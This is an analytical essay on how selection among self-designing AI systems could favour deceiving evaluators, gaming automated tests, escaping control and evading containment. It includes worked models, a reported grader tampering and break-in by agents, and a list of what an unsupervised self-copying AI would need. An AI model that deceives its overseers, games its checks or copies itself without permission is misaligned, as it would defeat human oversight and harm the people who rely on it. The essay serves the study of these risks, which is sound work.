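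Locking prevents a good design from disappearing when its successors are bad. Engineers can do much the same by keeping old weights and running them again if a new model turns out badly. But storing the weights isn't enough, because the copies have to keep receiving resources at the same rate, whatever happens around them. For example, GPT-4o's share of ChatGPT's use collapsed even though the model itself hadn't changed.

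As the locked programs take over, nearly every program in the population no longer designs anything new. Fitness approaches its maximum because a shrinking minority keeps exploring and the best of what it finds gets copied. The theorem therefore gives little support to hopes of endless self-improvement.

Without an upper limit, locking guarantees much less. A new program might be so fit that its descendants vastly outnumber all earlier programs, even though most of its successors are failures. If that keeps happening, failed programs can repeatedly make up a large part of the population, even as average fitness becomes extremely high. People could impose a limit by refusing to let any program's descendants have more than, say, three times its resources.

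High fitness also doesn't guarantee good results for people. If the average benefit at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly, then as fitness nears its maximum, the average benefit approaches the value expected there, which may be good or bad. The average is the wrong measure if a single rare program could cause a catastrophe.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris then splits fitness into two parts. One comes from real capability, and the other from misleading the people who allot resources:

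fitness = capability part + deception part.

He assumes that fitness has a limit, that locking holds and that the two traits vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under these conditions, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both approach their maximum. For example, if capability can add at most 2.0 and deception at most 0.2, a program needs the maximum of both to reach the highest possible fitness, 2.2. Since the population's fitness approaches 2.2, both contributions must approach their maximum.

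An invented example shows how quickly a small advantage can work. Two lines copy themselves exactly and are equally capable. The honest line has a fitness of 2.0. The other also misleads its evaluators and has a fitness of 2.2, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.1 relative to the honest line's each generation. If it starts with 1 percent of the population, its share after *t* generations is

0.01 × 1.1^*t* / (0.01 × 1.1^*t* + 0.99).

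| Generation | Deceptive share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 100 | 99% |

Average fitness rises from about 2.0 to nearly 2.2 over this period. People who relied on their own evaluations would therefore see steady improvement, even though the programs' work had not improved.

The shorter a generation is, the more alarming this becomes. If each generation takes three months to a year, 50 generations take between 12 and 50 years, which leaves people plenty of time to notice the change. If AI systems produced a new generation every day, the same change would take about seven weeks.

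The result also depends on the assumption that the traits are independent. Keeping up a false story may take computing power that could have gone into the work. If deception added 0.2 to fitness but reduced capability by 0.3, the deceptive line would have a fitness of 1.9 and would lose. Alternatively, more capable programs may also be better at deceiving people, in which case selection for capability would spread deception as a correlated trait, even before evaluators rewarded it. Harris's theorem shows what happens if deception raises fitness without reducing capability, but it doesn't settle which of these possibilities is more realistic.

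### Would automated tests help?

Harris provisionally suggests allocating resources according to objective tests instead of human judgement. If people's opinions don't affect a program's fitness, fooling them doesn't increase it, so the pressure towards that kind of deception disappears. Harris admits that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

This weakness is serious because the mathematics also applies to automated evaluators. The deception part of fitness could stand for any trick that raises a test score without doing useful work. If such tricks add to fitness and vary independently of capability, selection maximizes them too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's marker-deleting agent, for example, beat an automated test.

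Automated tests still have practical advantages. Engineers can run the same test on every program, keep its questions secret, and fix a flaw in the test for all programs at once. They can't fix people's weakness for flattery that way. Tests work best where a computer can check the whole result, as it can with a mathematical proof or a program that has to run faster without changing its output.

Much of the work of designing a successor has no clear answers. Someone has to judge whether a research direction is promising, or whether a new model would behave well in situations that nobody has tried. METR's evidence of acceleration comes largely from tasks that do have clear answers. If people allotted resources by the traits that are easy to test, other traits, including honesty towards users, could drift.

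People could use test scores to allot resources but veto programs that seem dishonest. That would remove only the clumsy deceivers, as tests before release do. A reasonable compromise might be to have one group write the tests, another investigate how programs got their scores and a third decide on funding, so that no single trick would work on all of them. Harris doesn't model this arrangement, and investigating would take more work as the number of programs grew.

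### How directed design changes selection

AI systems that design their successors can aim for particular improvements, as engineers do, which may make selection either weaker or stronger.

Selection weakens if the designs become more alike. Systems trained on similar text and tested on similar problems may all propose the same improvement. The whole population improves, but people have less variation to choose from. Design can also undo what selection favours. In the example with two lines, suppose one in ten of the deceptive programs' successors were honest because their designers or supervising engineers had removed the flaw. The deceptive line would then grow by a factor of 2.2 × 0.9, or 1.98, slightly less than the honest line's 2.0. Deceptive programs would slowly become a smaller share of the population, even though evaluators still rewarded deception.

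Selection raises average fitness faster when programs differ more in fitness. For a given average, the gain from each round is proportional to the variance, so doubling the spread between programs quadruples the gain. An AI system that can redesign a whole program might easily produce a wider spread of working programs than random edits would.

It also matters whether changes are aimed at a goal. A random change to a program is very unlikely to produce a persuasive false report, but a system that can predict what its evaluators will like might produce one on the first attempt. Selection could then act on the trait right away. Lo and Zhao's model has a similar danger, because its agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner if they search harder for the wrong target.

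If an AI system writes training data for its successor, the successor may inherit its preferences without anyone intending it. Student models have picked up a liking for owls this way, from lists of numbers written by a model that liked owls. Selection might not remove an unwanted preference passed on like this, because all the proposed successors could have it, however carefully people chose among them.

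### What the tree leaves out

Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. Its branches never rejoin, so no program can borrow code from another line, although AI developers do this constantly. Borrowing could help people by letting them take a useful idea from a deceptive line without the deception, but it could also spread the deception. If 1 percent of the honest line's successors picked it up each generation, deceptive programs would make up more than half of the population after 23 generations instead of 49.

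The programs also can't communicate with each other. Real AI systems might share warnings about tests, recommend each other's successors or report each other's cheating. The effect on selection would depend on which of these they did. Harris leaves coalitions and other strategic interactions between lines to later work.

Each program also proposes successors with the same probabilities whatever the evaluators reward. A real system could learn that evaluators had started checking its sources and propose a successor that cites better sources, or more convincing fake ones. That would make selection harder to predict and let a line of systems adapt before its less successful branches die out.

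People can also change the rules partway through. The model leaves this out, so its long-run results look more inevitable than they are. Suppose auditors in the two-line example start shutting down deceptive programs before they leave successors. If the auditors catch more than one in eleven each generation, the deceptive line grows more slowly than the honest one, and its share falls.

But deception takes many generations to remove if auditing starts late. If the auditors begin at generation 50, when 54 percent of programs are deceptive, and catch a fifth of them each generation, they need about 37 generations to get the share back to 1 percent. They also have to keep catching a fifth while the remaining programs adapt. If the auditors rely on AI systems from the deceptive line, they may catch far fewer.

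Harris assumes throughout that people control the computers, so a program that nobody funds has a fitness of zero, however good it is at designing successors. This assumption would no longer hold if AI systems could obtain computing power and copy themselves without permission.

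## What if AI systems could copy themselves without permission?

An AI system that could pay for its own computers would still reproduce even if people refused to fund it. Both sides of the domestication dispute regard this as the dangerous case. *The Selfish Machine* concedes that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of a similar danger in their ecosystem scenario.

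If AI systems could copy themselves without permission, the test for survival would change. An owner keeps a dog that suits him, but a stray leaves puppies if it finds food and avoids the dog catcher. A supervised AI system spreads when people approve of it. If it were unsupervised, it would spread by staying in operation and making copies, so reporting its own mistakes would bring no advantage and stopping when told to would be a handicap.

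An AI system that could copy itself without permission wouldn't need to be very intelligent to do harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus is extremely simple but still manipulates mammals. The Centre also argues that AI systems and people share some resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources that people need.

### A world of self-copying programs

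*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes what happened in Tierra, a simulated computer where no one chose which organisms reproduced. Thomas Ray, the University of Delaware biologist who wrote the paper, thought selection by an experimenter could never be as creative as natural selection, because it gave organisms no chance to succeed in ways the experimenter hadn't imagined.

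Tierra's memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. It found the markers at its two ends, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The programs took short turns on the processor. Once the memory was 80 percent full, with about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Tierra also changed instructions at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

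One such change turned a marker in the middle of the program into an end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which lacked the copying routine. They survived as parasites because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code.

Programs of 79 instructions then appeared and resisted these parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later got past their resistance. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were closely related, and some of their descendants could copy themselves only when next to a similar program. Finally, programs of 27 instructions occupied the space between these neighbours and exploited them.

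At the starting size, it took about 300,000 instructions for every program to copy itself once. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, or a few dozen generations at most. The whole arms race took about a billion instructions, or a little over 3,000 generations.

Ray still influenced the outcome. He set the mutation rate, decided how much processor time programs of different lengths received, and let them run each other's code. Without that last rule, the 45-instruction program would have died out. Tierra therefore shows that parasites can evolve without anyone selecting for them, but not that every self-copying system will produce them.

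Ray also made sure that Tierra's programs could not escape the simulation. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains that programs evolving on a real computer might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs used a machine language that no real computer runs, so outside the simulation they were only data. The researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer had suggested a modification of this kind about a year after the Internet worm of November 1988, a self-copying program that a student had released.

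An escaped AI system would have a different evolutionary history from a wild virus. In their April paper on evolvable AI, Müller and colleagues asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has only ever been domesticated. A reader of his essay added that even feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that stricter rules could have constrained the known routes by which animal diseases reach people.

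Boudry's point suggests that an escaped model would at first behave much as its developers had trained it to. The faster it changed, the sooner that behaviour could fade. Ray had to wait for random errors to change his programs, but the Hungarian centre expects evolvable AI to redesign itself and pass on what it learns.

### What an escaped AI would need

Tierra's programs got their memory and processor time for free. Outside a simulation, an AI system on its own would need at least four things:

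- **Its weights.** A company's model normally runs on the company's machines. An agent that copies only the software around the model still depends on the company to answer its requests. If a developer has published the weights, though, anyone can copy them.
- **Computing power.** Large models need expensive processors, and more copies need more of them.
- **Money.** Somebody has to pay for the processors and electricity, unless the system uses other people's machines without permission.
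- **Upkeep.** Machines break, accounts expire and software goes out of date.

Upkeep may be the hardest task for AI systems to do without people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes people restoring failed copies. One failure could affect many copies. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

A population of self-copying AI systems lasts only if the average copy starts at least one other before it stops running. Suppose copies run for an average of 30 days before someone finds them or their money runs out. If each starts a new copy every 40 days, it starts 0.75 on average, and the population dies out. The population would grow if each started one every 20 days, because the average would then be 1.5.

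### Ability in tests and events outside them

Self-copying experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI systems already have part of the ability to copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues, who cite these experiments, say the models' capabilities are improving at an alarming rate.

Making a copy is only the first step towards a lasting population. An experiment that shows a model can copy itself doesn't show that its copies could earn enough to keep running for months, recover from breakdowns and evade people trying to remove them. Müller and colleagues don't claim that any of this has happened. They write that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps" and that the catastrophe they fear still lies ahead.

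In 2026, OpenAI evaluated the abilities of roughly 1,200 AI agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reports that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and that about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Because this intrusion affected a company's working systems, it is stronger evidence of danger than a simulated one. But an intrusion alone doesn't start Darwinian evolution, which would require copies that keep running without permission, make further copies and pass on their differences.

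### Does containment breed resistance?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that if people tried to remove unauthorised copies, any imperfect control would favour the copies best at evading it. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria, because they kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones more room to multiply.

Control can seem to be working because the total number of escaped copies is falling, even while selection favors the copies that are harder to find. In an invented example, 10,000 of 10,001 escaped copies are ordinary and leave an average of 0.8 successors each, because people shut most of them down early. The remaining copy has a trait that makes it harder to find, so it leaves 1.2 on average.

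| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 1,074 | 6 | 1,080 |
| 20 | 115 | 38 | 154 |
| 30 | 12 | 237 | 250 |
| 40 | 1 | 1,470 | 1,471 |

These are averages, and a single resistant copy could easily die out by chance. If it doesn't, the total falls by almost 99 percent over about 23 generations and then starts to rise. By then most of the copies are resistant, so the methods that removed the others no longer work well enough to shrink the total.

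However, control can succeed without being perfect, as long as copies of every variant leave fewer than one successor each on average. If a second measure cut both figures by a fifth, resistant copies would leave an average of 0.96 successors. Their share of the population would still grow, but the population would eventually disappear. Similarly, health workers eradicated smallpox, the only human disease eradicated so far, without vaccinating everyone.

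The danger is that even a dying population of copies could produce a new variant that averages more than one successor per copy. Larger and longer-lived populations have more chances to produce such a variant, so the best time to act is early, while there are few copies. This supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's call to prevent escapes, but not the stronger claim that imperfect containment is bound to undermine itself.

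### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, because attempts to do so would select for evasion, but he doubts it would end the world. A hacker who writes a new computer virus gains an advantage for a while, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and Boudry expects a contest with feral AI to go similarly.

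Boudry allows one exception, in which an AI system with a slight advantage improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond. He considers this very implausible, since he finds that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory.

Computer viruses are a less relevant precedent than they seem because, as Ray pointed out, they copy themselves but don't evolve. Most random changes to ordinary machine code break it. People usually write the better viruses, so antivirus companies have spent decades competing with programmers rather than with natural selection. Viruses that alter their own code mostly change their appearance.

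Random changes usually break a computer program, so Ray had to invent a special language in which they often left a working one. This obstacle may not stop AI, because a language model can write the changes instead, as it does for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An escaped system that could do this would copy itself like a computer virus and also devise changes to its own code, as a skilled programmer would.

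Other differences favour the defenders. A virus is small enough to hide on almost any computer, while a large AI model needs expensive processors that use a lot of electricity, and their owners have good reason to notice if someone else is using them. Defenders would also have their own AI systems, probably many more of them and with better hardware. But an AI system that earned money could rent processors and look like an ordinary customer, so the owner might have no reason to complain.

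The comparison with parasites depends on whether feral AI would need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, but a system that could maintain its own machines would not need people to survive. Boudry notes that humans drove several species of large animals extinct in the last ice age. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would face competition from domesticated AI. That is plausible as long as the domesticated systems stay on people's side, which might depend on how people control them.

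### What penalties select for

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, whose model of helpful copies rests on people restoring them after accidents, also examines what happens when people penalize AI systems that don't help. The penalties might limit where a system can run or deny it computing power. The model has four types of AI:

- **Self-directed** systems put everything into making more copies and take the penalty if people catch them.
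- **Compliant** systems really do help people, at some cost to their own growth.
- **Display** systems are self-directed, but pay to look compliant.
- **Escape** systems pay to copy themselves through channels that people don't control.

A system can belong to any of these types without planning anything. It belongs to the display type, for example, if it inherits a trait that gets it past the evaluators.

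Let *π* be the share of new copies that a system loses when evaluators judge it self-directed, and *ε* the share of systems they misjudge. Helping people costs a fraction *c* of growth, faking costs *d* and escaping costs *e*. Compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty, the types grow by these factors:

self-directed: 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π*

compliant: (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*)

display: 1 − *d*

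escape: 1 − *e*

The second line includes the penalty because evaluators sometimes punish systems that really are helping. The last two lines leave it out because faking and escaping always work in the model. In the study's example, evaluators make mistakes 10 percent of the time, and the costs are 10 percent for helping, 15 percent for faking and 20 percent for escaping.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
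|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance is the most successful strategy only when the penalty for breaking the rules is between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is lower, systems do better by breaking the rules and taking the punishment. If it is higher, honest systems lose so much from mistaken punishments that systems that fake compliance outgrow them.

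The upper limit exists because evaluators make mistakes. If they misjudged 5 percent of systems instead of 10, compliance would win at any penalty above about 11 percent, with no upper limit. Better evaluation is therefore safer than heavier punishment. But if faking took as few resources as really helping, compliance would not win at any penalty.

A penalty that favours honest systems now could also come to favour escape if escaping becomes less of a disadvantage. If escaping reduced growth by 12 percent instead of 20, escape systems would grow by a factor of 0.88, and the 30 percent penalty would favour them instead of honest systems. The disadvantage presumably shrinks as AI gets better at finding money and maintaining its own machines.

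This part of the model leaves out accidents and rewards, and it keeps the costs fixed whatever people do. Real evaluators who increased a penalty might also look harder for fakes. The systems in the model inherit one type and keep it, but real AI systems might work out what the evaluators wanted and change their behaviour during a test.

### When people lose control or stop using it

According to the study, once penalties end, the systems that grow fastest under the new conditions take over, even if people had selected for helpfulness for years. Suppose being helpful reduces a system's growth by 5 percent, and people restore and reward helpful and self-directed systems equally. If a helpful line and a self-directed line started at the same size, the helpful one would be about a thirteenth the size of the other after 50 AI generations, which is roughly one human generation.

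If people still somewhat favour helpful systems, the change can be much slower. In simulations of three such cases, the mix of systems typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach its final state. At six months per generation, that is 300 to 1,100 years. The population would still look helpful for decades after the penalties ended, so its early behaviour would be a poor guide to its final state.

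People could also lose influence without changing their policy. After a widespread failure, they might be able to restore only a fixed number of copies. As the number of copies grows, each one's chance of rescue shrinks, so it gains less by helping people. Copies could instead use the same resources for their own backup systems. In the model, selection stops favouring helpfulness once these backups restore more copies than helping people would.

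Whether AI could wipe out humanity in this model depends on whether it can recover without people. If it can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies, so AI declines too and people get a chance to recover. Boudry's point about parasites holds in that case. If AI can recover and grow alone, the two populations may enter a race. More people can restore more copies, which makes it more worthwhile for AI to be helpful, but a growing AI population does more harm if it isn't helpful enough.

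The study ran 1,000 simulations of this race from one starting point, changing only the timing of failures. Human growth won in 52 percent of them. In one pair of runs, people did well after five early failures but declined after only one, because the five failures had slowed AI's growth and given people time to become more useful to it.

The 52 percent comes from parameters chosen for illustration, so it is not a forecast. According to the study, the real parameters are difficult to estimate. The study also assumes that self-directed AI harms human population growth and helpful AI aids it, without modelling how. In most of these calculations, AI adapts immediately to new conditions, but the simulations of what happens after penalties end suggest that this could take centuries. The more useful result is that AI's dependence on people protects them in two ways, by giving AI a reason to help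 and by limiting the damage if it doesn't.

### Could people and AI become one individual?

People and AI could also come to depend on each other so much that they were no longer separate populations. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that humans and AI might come to function as one unit, with selection acting on the combination. Similar mergers have happened before. The complex cells of animals and plants began as an association between two kinds of microbe.

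*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes early signs of a partnership between people and AI. AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education, and people increasingly rely on it to remember things and make decisions. In a future partnership, people might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

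Dependence alone would not create a new individual. People depend on wheat, but they don't reproduce with it as a unit. Rainey (2023) says in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that children would have to inherit the interactions with AI that affect survival and reproduction. Parents could pass these on simply by copying algorithms from their devices to the child's. Families would then differ in their combinations of people and AI, and some combinations might leave more descendants than others.

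In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares three routes. In the first, AI persists and changes which people thrive, as today's large systems might, but the combination of person and AI doesn't reproduce. In the second, AI reproduces independently and forms partnerships with people. Both sides would have to benefit and be able to punish or avoid partners that cheated. In the third, customs or laws ensure that children inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use.

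The second route begins with the independent reproduction that worries both sides of the domestication dispute, and it need not end in partnership. Rainey gives transmissible cancer as an example of a lineage that arose inside an organism and then broke away. Tumours that pass between Tasmanian devils began as one animal's cells, but they now evolve as a separate population and harm the devils.

The third route doesn't require AI to escape, but today's products don't fit it well. Companies update their models for everyone at once, so a child's assistant is probably more like other children's assistants than like the one her parents used at her age. That fails even Godfrey-Smith's loose test of inheritance. An AI system might also be dozens of generations out of date by the time a child inherited it. Personal records and settings could outlast the model, so parents are more likely to pass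 those on.

Businesses could meet the conditions sooner. Rainey points out that firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and get a firm much like the first. Markets would then select among combinations of people and AI, possibly in years rather than human generations.

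Hochberg says that such a transition need not be threatening, since earlier ones produced more complex and stable forms of life despite a loss of autonomy. Rainey is less reassuring, because having created AI would not guarantee people the controlling role. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. In firms, Rainey expects selection to favour keeping employees who comply with AI-run routines, which could happen without any AI system escaping.
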